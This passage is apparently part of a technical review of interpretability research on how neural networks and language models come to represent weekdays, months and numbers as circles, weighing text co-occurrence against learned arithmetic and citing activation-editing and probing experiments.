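ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is an adjustable offset for each word. Each column of W is the vector for one word. Training rewards only an accurate copy, so the network never predicts a next word or calculates a date.

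With m = 1,000, PCA on the twelve month vectors gave a circle in calendar order, the same shape that PCA gives for the months in the raw data. A network without the ReLU would have to learn this circle, because the best it can do is project onto the principal components of the data. The ReLU allows other solutions, but the network still learned the circle.

To see why, split the value that the network computes for word i, before the ReLU, into parts:

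‖wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩xⱼ + bᵢ, summed over all other words j.

The first part comes from the word itself. The sum is interference, which is the contribution of every other word whose vector is not perpendicular to wᵢ. Earlier work on such networks mostly treated interference as noise to keep small or filter out. Prieto and colleagues show that interference helps when words are correlated, and call this constructive interference.

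When "Christmas" is the only word in the input, the network reconstructs its value as about 0.2 instead of 1. In a real passage, "December" and other related words raise the value because their vectors point in a similar direction. Interference from other words improved the result in 81% of the validation passages that contained "Christmas". A passage with "December" but no "Christmas" could produce a false positive, but the negative offset and the ReLU suppress it. If all twelve months are present, as in a table of monthly rainfall, their contributions almost cancel because their vectors are spread around the circle.

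Placing the months in a circle saves space because the network uses a few shared directions for the time of year. Words such as "Christmas" and "summer" lie in the direction of their months.

The result also appeared in another network design. Prieto and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to list which words had appeared so far in a text. The months formed an ordered ring in its output weights. The days of the week also formed one in their networks trained on OpenWebText.

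### Wider networks lose the circle

If the circle is a way to save space, it should disappear when the network has enough dimensions, and it did in a test with twelve artificial "months" whose correlations were cyclic. The autoencoder learned a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, it instead arranged the months in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. The months in a pair interfere with each other only negatively, and the ReLU removes negative values. With twelve dimensions, each month had its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, and the network copied its input almost perfectly.

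On WikiText-103, Prieto and colleagues compared the months with the first ten Roman numerals in networks of many widths. They measured the total size of the inner products between different words in each group, which is zero when all the vectors are perpendicular. In narrow networks, both groups were arranged in order. As the width grew, the months became nearly perpendicular first, while the Roman numerals still had an ordered shape. (A caption in the paper's appendix has this reversed, apparently by mistake.) The months probably separated first because their names are common in Wikipedia, so the network reduces its total copying error more by giving each of them its own direction.

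Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours the shared arrangement. Giving each word its own direction of length one adds about one unit of squared weight per word, or 10,000 in total. Projecting all the words onto m shared dimensions adds only m units, or 800 when m is 800. In networks with 800 dimensions, clusters of related words such as sports terms or first names were faint without weight decay and clear with it. The comparison plotted these clusters, so the claim that weight decay also preserves the circle of months in wider networks is an inference from the same argument.

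Language models have circles even though they are thousands of dimensions wide. One reason may be that they still have far more tokens to represent than dimensions. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions for a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, or 111 tokens per dimension, while the autoencoder with the circle of months had ten words per dimension. The comparison is rough, because a language model has to represent far more than the current word but, unlike the autoencoder, doesn't have to store a list of 10,000 separate words at once.

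The training objective is probably the more important difference. An autoencoder only has to tell the months apart, and perpendicular vectors are ideal for that. Word2vec is trained to make inner products match co-occurrence, so extra dimensions make its circle match the text statistics more closely instead of making it disappear. Next-word prediction seems closer to word2vec. "In late November" and "in early December" have similar likely continuations, and a model can reuse what it learns about one for the other only if their activations overlap. So a circle in a wide language model doesn't count against the text explanation, even though the lack of one in a wide autoencoder might suggest that it does.

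If lack of space were the main cause, circles should weaken as language models get wider. The limited evidence suggests the opposite. Tiblias and colleagues found that a circle fitted dates somewhat better in a 70-billion-parameter Llama than in the smaller models. A cleaner test would measure the first harmonic's share of the variance in each Pythia model, because these models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters but were trained on the same text.

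### A new order for the days within a prompt

A prompt can also change the statistics of words without any retraining. In *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed unrelated words such as "apple" and "sand" on an invented ring and gave Llama-3.1-8B a long list of neighbouring pairs. After enough pairs, the words' average activations formed that ring in the first two principal components.

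They then did the same with the weekdays in a shuffled order. The calendar circle stayed in the first two components, and a new circle appeared in the third and fourth. The model's predictions changed more completely than its representations. At first it continued the pairs in calendar order, but that tendency dropped quickly and the new order gradually took over. Llama's calendar circle is evidently hard to remove, but it doesn't prevent the model from following another order.

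Part of the new ring in the third and fourth components could have been there before the prompt. The ring linked only days that are not neighbours in the week, and the higher harmonics of the weekday shape learned in training are also rings, in orders such as Monday, Wednesday, Friday, Sunday. But Park and colleagues found that the squared distances between days linked in the new ring fell in these components as the prompt grew, so the prompt must have produced at least some of the structure.

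It may have done so through a simple mechanism. ICLR Blogposts' *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* points to previous-token heads, parts of the network that copy information from each token to the next one. If "apple" keeps following its neighbours on the invented map, its average activation becomes a mixture of "apple" and those neighbours. The post tested this on a 4 × 4 grid of words, starting with 16 random vectors and adding to each the average of its neighbours. One round of this was enough for PCA to show the grid. In Llama, switching off the 32 strongest previous-token heads disrupted the grid and cut accuracy from about 90% to 30%.

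The same mixing would work on a ring. With seven equidistant points, adding to each the average of its two neighbours on the ring raises the first harmonic's share of the variance from 33% to 81%. The post does not include a test on weekdays, and according to the post, mixing alone doesn't explain why the grid appears only late in a long prompt.

A model that forms such a shape may still struggle to use it. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 models on grids and lines of words in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*. The models reliably continued a sequence when they could do so immediately. They struggled when the sequence was in the user's message and the answer had to come a few tokens later, although the layout in their activations was just as good. Lepori and colleagues call these representations largely "inert". Park and colleagues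 did find some effect on the output for unrelated words arranged in a ring. When they moved a word's activation to another word's place, the share of top predictions that were valid for the new place rose from 20% to 61%.

In these small-scale experiments, neighbouring words produce a matching shape, with little sign that the shape has to be useful before it forms. The experiments are weaker evidence about how pretraining forms the weekday circle. Gupta and colleagues found that natural text shifts all seven days together, so ordinary prompts do not even rotate the circle.

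### Training on a different calendar

Nobody appears to have published the direct test, which would be to train a language model on text with an altered or invented calendar. In the nearest experiment, Fu and colleagues trained 300-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of web text after changing how numbers appear in it, and examined the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999.

In one version, they replaced every number with a random one, drawn so that each number stayed as common as before. The embeddings still had strong waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, because round numbers are more common than others, which is enough to produce those waves. But a linear probe's score at recovering a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10 fell to chance. In another version, they exchanged the numbers in one text for those in another, which kept the numbers' sequence but cut their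 link to the surrounding words. The probe's score dropped substantially. Surrounding words evidently help organise numbers, much as "ski" and "beach" help organise months.

This only partly supports the explanation based on text statistics. Random replacement destroys the co-occurrence of numbers, but it also destroys every correct sum and date, so a model trained on the altered text has neither source of structure.

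Hong, Ma and Zhao (2026), in *Manifold Pretraining Engineering*, changed the training objective instead of the text, adding a penalty that pulls a concept's activations towards a chosen shape, such as a helix for numbers or a circle for months. The helix penalty raised a 53-million-parameter model's accuracy on new addition problems, averaged over training, from 18% to 70%. Shuffling the numbers on the helix made learning worse. A suitable shape can speed up learning, but this does not show where models normally get such shapes.

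They also observed that in OLMo-2-7B, the geometry of the months formed long before the model could answer questions such as what comes three months after March. This bears more directly on the question, because it is the order we would expect if the shape comes from text and the ability to calculate develops later.

An invented calendar could separate the two explanations, but only if the text statistics and the arithmetic imply different orders. One could invent seven day names, write passages in which they co-occur according to one order, and add exercises such as "two days after" that follow another. If the exercises cover every starting day and every step from zero to six equally often, each pair of start and answer appears equally often, so the exercises favour no order through co-occurrence. The second order must also not be one that the first order's harmonics already contain. Swapping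 "March" and "September" throughout the training text would not separate the explanations, because both predict the same circle with the two names swapped.

A circle in the order of the passages would show that text statistics shape it even when the calculations require a different order. If the circle followed the order of the exercises instead, that would suggest the calculations shape it. The model might also learn both circles, perhaps in different components, as Llama did with the shuffled weekdays. Comparing checkpoints from before and after the model learns the exercises would show which circle came first. Hong and colleagues trained their smallest models on 300 million tokens, so a first version of this experiment would need little compute.

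## Can training on a task produce a circle that word co-occurrence would not?

An invented calendar would separate the effects of date arithmetic and word co-occurrence in a language model. Since 2022, researchers have run a simpler experiment, training small networks only on modular addition, with no text. These networks arrange numbers in circles, but usually not in counting order, which weakens the case that date arithmetic explains the calendar circles.

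### Circles from sums alone

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, trained a small transformer to add whole numbers from 0 to 52, wrapping around at 53 so that 50 + 10 gives 7. Each number started as a random vector with 256 entries. The network first memorised its training examples but failed on new ones, and at that stage PCA showed no structure in the vectors. Accuracy on new sums rose only later, a delay that researchers call grokking. When that accuracy reached 100%, the vectors formed a circle in the first two principal components.

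Co-occurrence cannot explain this circle, because 7 appears with 8 no more often than with 30 in the full table of sums. Training on a random part of the table changes these frequencies only by chance.

Liu and colleagues use a simpler network to explain why an ordered arrangement helps with new sums. The network adds the vectors for the two numbers and passes the total to a decoder. If the numbers are evenly spaced along a line, the vectors for 5 and 9 have the same total as those for 6 and 8, so a decoder that has learned one sum also gets the other right. On a circle, pairs with the same answer have different totals, but these all lie on a single line through the centre, so the decoder can still treat them alike.

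*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how a one-layer transformer gets its answers to sums that wrap around at 113. The network was trained on 30% of these sums and solved the others after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

Its method is easier to follow with weekdays, such as finding the day four days after Saturday. If Monday is day 0, Saturday is day 5. Each day is a turn of 51.4°, so Saturday is at 257.1° and four days is a turn of 205.7°. Adding these gives 462.9°, a full turn plus 102.9°, which is Wednesday's position.

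The network holds the cosines and sines of the angles instead of the angles themselves, so it combines them with the standard identities:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

For this sum, they give −0.22 and 0.97, which are Wednesday's coordinates. The network then scores each day by the cosine of its angle from that point. Wednesday scores 1, Tuesday and Thursday score 0.62, and the other four score below zero.

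With 113 numbers on a circle, the second-best answer scores 0.998, too close to the right answer's score of 1. The network therefore adds up the scores from five circles, each with the numbers in a different order, so that only the right answer scores highly on all of them. When Nanda and colleagues removed everything except these five circles from the output, the network's error fell by 70%. When they removed the circles from its last hidden layer, the network did worse than guessing. These results are much better evidence than a PCA plot that the network uses its circles.

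### The task does not choose calendar order

Rotation can work just as well when the days are out of order. For example, if the days go around the circle as Monday, Saturday, Thursday, Tuesday, Sunday, Friday, Wednesday, one day forward is a turn of 154.3°. Saturday is at 51.4°, and adding four days is a turn of 257.1°, which leads to Wednesday at 308.6°. Another out-of-order circle, with Friday next to Monday, also works. A network trained only on weekday sums could use either of these circles or the one in calendar order.

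Networks trained to add numbers do arrange them in orders other than counting order. On one of the circles in Nanda's main network, counting from 0 to 112 goes around 14 times, and each number sits between the numbers 8 above and 8 below it. Nanda and colleagues repeated the training from four other random starting points.

| Network | Turns made by each circle when counting from 0 to 112 |
|---|---|
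| Main | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Second | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Third | 40, 44, 53 |
| Fourth | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Fifth | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

None of the five networks used the circle that goes around once, which corresponds to calendar order. With 56 possible circles, this would often happen by chance, so it doesn't show that networks are less likely to learn that circle than the others.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how training selects a frequency, meaning a number of turns around the circle. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies. The frequency that starts out strongest and best aligned between the neuron's input and output weights grows exponentially faster than the others, until only it remains. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) notes that a circle for a prime modulus keeps cyclic order only up to a permutation.

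A network that adds by rotation may not have a single dominant circle. In a 512-neuron network that He and colleagues trained on addition modulo 23, the neurons together covered all 11 possible frequencies. If all 11 were equally strong, the 23 numbers would be equidistant from one another and PCA would find no preferred plane.

Training on a task explains why a model would have some circle, but not why Llama, Mistral and GPT-2 models all put the weekdays in calendar order. Text statistics explain the order, because when the similarity between days falls steadily with distance, the circle in calendar order is the strongest. The task explains even less about months. A month's positions in a cycle of three and a cycle of four are enough to identify it, so a network could add months without putting all twelve on one circle.

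Date problems with short steps, such as "two days after Saturday", make nearby days appear together more often. So if real date problems favour calendar order because people mostly write about short steps, that is still an effect of co-occurrence.

The two causes could also work together. If the frequency with an initial advantage comes to dominate during training, then in a language model that has already learned the calendar circle from text, that circle's frequency would have a clear advantage when the model begins to learn date arithmetic. Training on date arithmetic might then strengthen the existing circle. This is a conjecture, because He's result concerns networks with random starting weights, but comparing the first harmonic's strength before and after training a language model on date problems would test it.

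A task is itself a pattern in the training data, so the boundary between "task" and "statistics" depends on how many words are counted together. *Context Staircase* (Yao, Hang and Xu, 2026) sorts the statistics of a training set by how much context they include, and finds that networks with small starting weights learn the simplest ones first. In ordinary addition, small numbers tend to go with small answers, and the number vectors first formed an ordered line that matched counts of how often each number appears with each answer. Odd and even numbers separated later, matching counts that also include the other number in the sum.

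In modular addition, the simplest co-occurrence counts are uniform. Counting each number together with its partner and answer captures the task, but no two numbers share both a partner and an answer, so these counts make all numbers equally different from each other and contain every circle to the same degree. For text, by contrast, Yao and colleagues report cyclic relations among the weekdays in statistics taken directly from language corpora.

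### Two kinds of feature with the same shape

Prieto and colleagues, whose bag-of-words networks learned a circle of months from text, also trained a network on sums that wrap around at 113. The network represented each number as a vector with 100 entries and passed the vectors for the two numbers being added through three hidden layers. The researchers identified the directions that encode the sines and cosines the network needs, then tested the network with only those directions kept and with only those directions removed.

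They did the same with a second task, in which a network has to identify which of eight compass directions leads from one American city to another. The useful values for this task are each city's two coordinates.

| What remained in the vectors | Correct sums | Correct compass directions |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 97.9% |
| Only the useful values | 94.0% | 93.2% |
| Everything except the useful values | 3.1% | 22.4% |

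Guessing would get 0.9% of the sums right. Removing over 90% of the dimensions thus did little harm to performance, while removing the few that hold the circles nearly destroyed it. The compass task, like the sums, uses each pair of inputs only once, so the map of cities cannot come from co-occurrence either. The map is also accurate, since a linear probe trained on some of the cities predicted the coordinates of the others with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is perfect.

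Prieto and colleagues use these results to distinguish two kinds of feature. A presence-coding feature records whether something is there, such as whether the current token is "cat", and a linear classifier can detect it. Such features need no particular arrangement, so any order among them comes from correlations in the data and limited space. A value-coding feature is a quantity that a linear function can recover, such as a latitude or the cosine of an angle. Plotting two of these quantities against each other produces a map or a circle even if the inputs are uncorrelated.

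One proposed way to tell whether a circle comes from word co-occurrence or from training on a task is to check whether its shape follows the real pattern of co-occurrence. The circle of months in bag-of-words networks follows that pattern, but the circle of numbers in modular addition does not.

If co-occurrence cannot account for a shape, something else must have produced it. A shape that matches co-occurrence is harder to interpret, because a model could inherit a circle from the text and then calculate with it. A weekday circle also fits both definitions, because on a regular heptagon one linear function can separate Monday from the other days and another can read off the cosine of its angle. The informative cases are those where text and task would produce different shapes. Prieto and colleagues leave separating the two in realistic models to future work.

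### When several tasks share a map

Several tasks together might determine the shape of a representation even if a single task does not. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained transformers on questions about 5,075 real cities, each identified only by a code number. The seven kinds of question included the distance between two cities and whether the lines joining two pairs of cities cross. The models never received coordinates.

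The models trained on a single task did not all appear to learn the same map, although linear probes could recover the coordinates from most of them. Training on distance questions produced thread-like structures, angle questions produced a surface, and compass questions produced fragmented clusters. CKA scores between models were low for some pairs of tasks, and they varied even between models trained on the same task from different random starts.

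Training on two tasks at once made the models' representations much more alike, including those of models that had no task in common. Their average CKA reached about 0.85 in the later layers, and adding a third task raised it little further. This is the best controlled evidence that using the same information for several tasks can make separately trained models develop similar representations. Weekdays appear in many settings in language models' training text, including date sums, timetables and working hours, so the same process could make the models' weekday circles more similar. However, Park computed all seven kinds of answer from the same coordinates, and the uses of weekdays in text may not depend on a single circle to the same extent.

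### The same waves in every network

Fu and colleagues made the closest controlled comparison of text and task, although they studied numbers instead of calendar words. They trained several kinds of network, most with around 300 million parameters, on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. They then measured two properties of the vectors for the numbers 0 to 999.

The first was the strength of repeating waves. For a period T, they combined the vectors e(n) of all N numbers with weights that complete a turn every T numbers:

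F = (1/√N) Σ e(n) e^(−2πin/T)

A large ‖F‖² compared with neighbouring periods is a spike. The second measure was how well a linear probe could recover a number's remainder after division by T. For T = 10, the remainder is just the last digit. They scored the probe with

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T),

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect result, and reported it as a percentage. A score of 85 for the last digit means that the probe gets it right 87% of the time.

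Fu and colleagues found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in everything they examined, including GPT, Llama and DeepSeek models, non-transformer models, and the word embeddings GloVe and FastText. The probe scores were far less uniform. The table gives the scores for the last digit in the networks they trained themselves, using two optimisers (the rules that update a network's weights during training).

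| Network | Trained with Muon | Trained with AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM | – | Near 0 |

Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, both recent designs, carry a running summary of the text forward, as does the much older LSTM. Word2vec scored 29.3 on the same text. Muon did better than the other optimiser on two of the three designs and slightly worse on the third.

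The LSTM has a stronger wave at period 10 than the transformer, but a probe can't recover the last digit from its vectors. A small example shows how this is possible. If the even numbers from 0 to 9 all sit at position 0 on a line and the odd ones at position 1, a single cut at 0.5 separates them. Shifting each successive pair two units further than the last puts every number n at position n. Odd and even numbers then alternate, and the best single cut classifies only six of the ten correctly.

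The period-2 wave is equally strong in both arrangements. Its strength depends on the sum of the even numbers' positions minus the sum of the odd numbers' positions, which is −5 in both cases (0 − 5 in the first and 20 − 25 in the second). Moving the pairs apart shifts both groups equally, so the difference between their averages stays the same even as the groups become thoroughly mixed. Fu and colleagues prove that a spike of any size can occur with a probe score arbitrarily close to chance.

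The same thing happened in the LSTM, where the vectors for numbers with the same last digit were so spread out that they overlapped with those for other last digits. Adding residual connections, which carry each layer's input past the layer, raised the LSTM's scores to 39 for the last digit and 85 for odd and even. Both networks had the same training text, so the difference between the LSTM and the transformer came from their design.

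These models would all seem to have learned the same thing if one compared only their spikes. Comparing calendar circles only by their order or their plots carries a similar risk.

### Which parts of the text matter?

Some of Fu's altered training texts changed how much of the text the model could use at once. One series let each number interact with only a few others, and another cut the text into short windows. The researchers used the transformer with Muon throughout.

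| Change | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers in view together | 77.2 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most 2 numbers in view together | 53.0 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| Windows of 4 tokens | 47.4 |
| Only 1 number in view | 45.0 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers exchanged between texts | 28.8 |
| Every number replaced at random | About 0 |

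The spikes survived every one of these changes.

The model trained with only one number in view at a time cannot learn from sums, so its score of 45.0 must come from the words around each number. It also scored 85.9 for odd and even. Karkada and colleagues found something similar in a word embedding, where the circle of months survived after they erased the months' co-occurrence with each other. Fu's result shows that surrounding words can also organise a cyclic property in a trained language model.

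The score is lower, at 28.8, when numbers keep their sequence but move to other texts, so surrounding words seem to matter more than neighbouring numbers. The score rises from 45.0 to 85.4 when numbers can interact freely, but this could be due to numbers that often occur together or to calculations in the text.

Structure learned from text also helps with a later task. Fu and colleagues trained two of these models further on addition with six-digit and nine-digit numbers. The model trained on the original text learned faster than the one trained on text with randomly replaced numbers. This does not prove that the arrangement of the number vectors made the difference, because the random replacement may have harmed other things the model learned.

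### Addition without any text

Fu and colleagues also trained transformers of the same size on addition problems alone. The outcome depended on how many tokens each number took.

When the numbers had up to nine digits, both optimisers produced sharp spikes and almost perfect linear-probe scores for periods 2, 5 and 10. A circular probe, which projects each number onto a circle and reads its last digit from the angle, was right 84% of the time. When every number and answer fitted in one token, the waves varied with the optimiser and the random start, the linear probes stayed near chance, and the circular probe was right only 11% of the time. With AdamW, the single-token network eventually solved new sums from one random start but never from another.

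Splitting numbers into tokens makes ordinary addition wrap around. For example, suppose a model with three digits per token adds 123,456 and 456,789. The last tokens give 456 + 789 = 1,245, so the answer's last token is 245 and the 1 is carried. The first tokens then give 123 + 456 + 1 = 580. Each token of the answer is a sum that wraps around at 1,000. These networks use the same vectors to read numbers and to score possible answers, so training on addition directly shapes the number vectors.

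Sums that fit in one token never wrap around, and many arrangements solve them. To check that tokenisation was responsible, Fu and colleagues trained on six-digit addition with two tokenisers. The one that splits numbers into three-digit groups produced the usual spikes and high probe scores, while the one that keeps most six-digit numbers whole produced neither.

The periods that appear depend on the base used in training. Training on sums in base 15 produced representations of remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15, instead of the 2, 5 and 10 seen with base 10. Training in base 16 produced waves at arbitrary periods, and probes scored at chance. Fu and colleagues suggest that a network can split a cycle of 10 into independent cycles of 2 and 5, and a cycle of 15 into cycles of 3 and 5, but cannot split a cycle of 16 this way. A cycle of 113 cannot be split this way either, and its circles also came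 in arbitrary orders.

A researcher who saw only the finished vectors would have trouble telling whether text or multi-token addition had produced them.

### From numbers to days and months

Fu and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to the calendar, and some of those results cannot carry over directly. A hundred of the numbers below 1,000 end in 3, and their vectors may be clustered or scattered, whereas the week has only one Wednesday. Once a study has averaged each weekday into a single point, a linear probe can separate all seven points on a circle, so the averaged circle cannot have the LSTM's problem.

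Two models might have identical rings of averages even if individual mentions of Monday and Tuesday overlap in only one of them. Comparing averages would miss this difference, which is a real possibility given the wide scatter that Gupta and colleagues found in web text.

The frequency of round numbers is enough to produce the spikes, which have no close counterpart in the calendar either. Some weekdays are more common than others, but frequency gives only one value per day, so it can arrange the days along a line but not around a loop.

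The negative result for single-token addition should not count against the idea that training on date arithmetic could produce a circle. Weekday sums have to wrap around and Fu's sums did not, so weekday sums are more like Nanda's, even though each day is a single token. The bigger difference from Nanda's case is that Nanda's network was trained only on modular addition, while date problems are a tiny part of a language model's training data.

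If calendar arithmetic strongly shaped language models, one might expect their representations of numbers to encode the remainder after division by 7. To find the day 23 days after Monday by rotation, for example, a model needs the remainder of 23 after division by 7. Fu and colleagues probed eight pretrained models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters and recovered the last digit almost perfectly in all of them. Probes for the remainder after division by 7 stayed near chance in seven of the eight, and also in those models' middle layers when the numbers were longer. DeepSeek-V3, the largest, scored 84, but it also scored 99 for division by 3 and 92 for division by 9, which the calendar does not explain. The low scores fit the finding by Feucht and colleagues that Llama-3.1-8B does calendar sums with base-10 addition, which relies on periods already in its number representations.

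## Do models calculate with the circles they hold?

GPT-2 has circles for weekdays and months, but it answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions correctly, which is about what guessing would give. On the same questions, Engels and colleagues found that Mistral 7B got 31 weekdays and 125 months right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. Having a circle is evidently not enough for date arithmetic. Models that can do the arithmetic might use their circles for all of it, part of it or none of it.

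Neither model seems to have a general method for modular addition. Both failed on problems written in mathematical notation, such as "5 + 3 (mod 7) ≡", although the weekday questions are the same problems worded differently.

Their mistakes follow patterns. Of Mistral's 37 wrong answers, 30 are exactly one step too early, such as answering Thursday for four days from Monday. Random imprecision would overshoot as often as it undershoots, so this looks more like a systematic slip, perhaps counting the starting day as day one. In 18 of its 20 weekday errors, Llama 3 8B answered Tuesday or Thursday, including Thursday for one day from Friday. A model could make either kind of mistake whether it rotates around a circle or adds ordinary numbers, so the researchers had to change the activations to tell which it does.

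### Moving Monday to Thursday's place

Take the prompt "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is". To make the model treat Monday as Thursday, Engels and colleagues first collected the activations at the day's name, at one layer, for all 49 prompts. They reduced these to five principal components and fitted a circular probe, which maps the five numbers to the day's ideal point c on a circle. They then replaced the activation at "Monday" with

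x* = x̄ + WᵀP⁺(c(Thursday) − PWx̄).

Here x̄ is the average activation over all the prompts, W extracts the five components and P is the probe. PWx̄ is where the probe puts the average activation in the circle's plane. P⁺ reverses the probe as far as possible, turning a position in the plane back into five components, and Wᵀ turns those into a full activation. The result has Thursday's position in the plane and average values for everything else, and it isn't copied from a run in which the prompt named Thursday.

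The answer should then move from Wednesday to Saturday. The researchers measured this shift with logits, the scores a model converts into probabilities for the next token. They subtracted the new answer's logit from the old answer's and averaged the differences over 294 edits for weekdays and 1,584 for months. An average of −2 means the new answer is typically about seven times as likely as the old one.

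This edit had its strongest effect on weekdays in the early layers, where it did almost as much as replacing the whole activation. The effect dropped off around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the starting day or month to the final token of the prompt. Editing the original in later layers doesn't change that copy.

The circular edit also usually worked better than swapping all five components, but the comparison is uneven. The circular edit replaced the rest of the activation with its average, while the swap left the rest unchanged, so traces of the original day could remain there.

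A more convincing version used the plane that the sparse autoencoder had found in Mistral's layer 8. It is more convincing because a probe has far less freedom to fit the data in two dimensions than in five, and because this plane did not come from the arithmetic prompts. At layer 8, editing in this plane gave an average logit difference of −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the ordinary probe. This means the new answer was typically about 7 times as likely as the old one, compared with about 13 times for the ordinary probe. The autoencoder's plane also worked better at other layers. When the researchers used both layer 8 probes at layer 6, the autoencoder's gave −2.32, while the ordinary one gave 0.03, or no effect.

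All these edits show that the position in the plane is sufficient to set the day the model starts from. They do not test whether it is necessary, which would require removing only the plane and keeping everything else. They also do not distinguish rotation from other ways of getting the answer. A model that recognised Thursday from its angle and then counted along a list to Saturday would respond in the same way as one that rotated the angle by 102.9°.

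Engels and colleagues did look for a circle of answers at the final token, but PCA showed no clear one because the starting day and the interval were mixed in. They used regression to subtract what each of these explained separately, and the remainder at layer 25 of Mistral formed a very clear circle of answers. They suggested that the model might add angles, as small networks trained on modular addition do. But they also found that the answer forms between about layers 20 and 25, so the circle at layer 25 could represent the finished answer, however Mistral computed it.

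### Six plus August makes fourteen

Feucht and colleagues investigated where the starting month and the interval first combine in Llama-3.1-8B's calculation. Each layer of the model has two parts. Attention copies information between tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), made up of simple units called neurons, transforms the activation at each token separately.

The method searches for a few directions in the activation that encode one part of the problem, such as the starting month. For example, suppose the two prompts are "six months after October" and "two months after April". If the directions encode the starting month, copying the values along them from the first prompt into the second should make the model answer December, two months after October. The score is the percentage of such swaps that give the predicted answer. The table shows the scores at the final token, just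 before and just after the MLP in layer 18.

| Questions | Starting value, before | Interval, before | Answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain sums | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

After the MLP, the score for the starting month falls by about 80 points. The two inputs enter the MLP separately and leave as a combined result, so this one MLP does much of the calculation. In plain sums, the two numbers are harder to separate, but the result appears at the same point.

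If Llama rotated around the month circle, we would expect that circle to appear at the final token in layer 18. Circular probes did not reliably find a circle of answers at that token until layers 22 to 25. This is weak evidence against rotation by itself, because Feucht and colleagues limited their probes to five principal components, and in Mistral, PCA did not reveal the circle of answers until Engels and colleagues subtracted the starting day and the interval.

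Swaps between different kinds of question are much stronger evidence. Feucht and colleagues took the result of "6+8=" at layer 18 and put it into an unrelated question about months. The model tended to answer February, the second month, because 14 minus 12 is 2. The swap worked at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For months, it worked about as often as the model answers correctly without interference.

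They then made the swap in the other direction, from "six months after August" into a plain sum, and the model answered 14. Such swaps produced the predicted sum more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too large, such as 114. The model never answered with a month.

This test can distinguish addition from rotation because different sums can lead to the same month. Two months after January and six months after September are both March, but the sums are 3 and 15. On a circle of twelve months, both results are the same point, which doesn't record how many times the calculation went around. When Feucht and colleagues moved the results into plain addition problems, Llama gave different numbers for them.

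The same test works on questions that Llama gets wrong, such as which month is twenty months after October. In 63% of swaps from such questions, the plain sum came out as the correct total, which is 30 in this example. Llama had often added correctly but then failed to convert the total into a month.

The evidence for weekdays is less clear. The swaps made sense only if Monday counted as 5, rather than the expected 1. In another experiment, the results were most consistent with Saturday as 0. These two numberings partly agree, because counting from Monday as 5 makes Saturday 10, which has the same last digit as 0. Feucht and colleagues call the situation "messy" and do not claim to know how the model numbers the days. The case for ordinary addition is therefore clearest for months.

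### The circles that do the adding

Llama does use circles to add, but the circles represent numbers. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on plain sums and found waves that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 numbers. Each wave places the sum on a circle, where its position gives the remainder after division by the period. For six months after August (8 + 6 = 14), the model would need "even" on the circle of period 2 and 4 on the circles of periods 5 and 10. On the circle of period 20 it would need 14, whereas three months after January (1 + 3 = 4) would need 4.

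To test whether the model uses these circles to answer month questions, the researchers set them to a chosen number while the model processed one. Setting them to 6 should give June, whatever the question. This worked on average, even though the probes' training data included no months. But the researchers had to make the signal ten times stronger than normal, and the intervention largely failed for some prompts, including "Three months after January". The number circles seem to carry only part of the information that later layers use.

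Next, they searched layer 18 for the neurons whose output points most strongly along the directions for the sum. Using a cut-off chosen by eye, they kept 28 neurons for plain sums, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer's MLP. The same cut-off gave 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of the hours neurons were among the original 28. Goodfire, the company where several of the researchers are based, calls this an "addition module" in its account of the work, *a geometric calculator*.

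Each neuron multiplies two quantities that it computes from the activation. For questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons had one quantity that depended mainly on the starting value and another that depended mainly on the interval. The identities for adding angles require products like these. The neurons fall into groups, one for each period, and the outputs of each group add up to a vector that points to roughly the right place on the circle for that period.

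The researchers measured accuracy with the 28 neurons set to zero, and again with every other neuron in that MLP set to zero.

| Questions | Normal | Only the 28 active | The 28 set to zero | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, up to 7 days ahead | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Months, up to 12 months ahead | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Hours, up to 24 hours ahead | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Plain sums, numbers 1 to 100 | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

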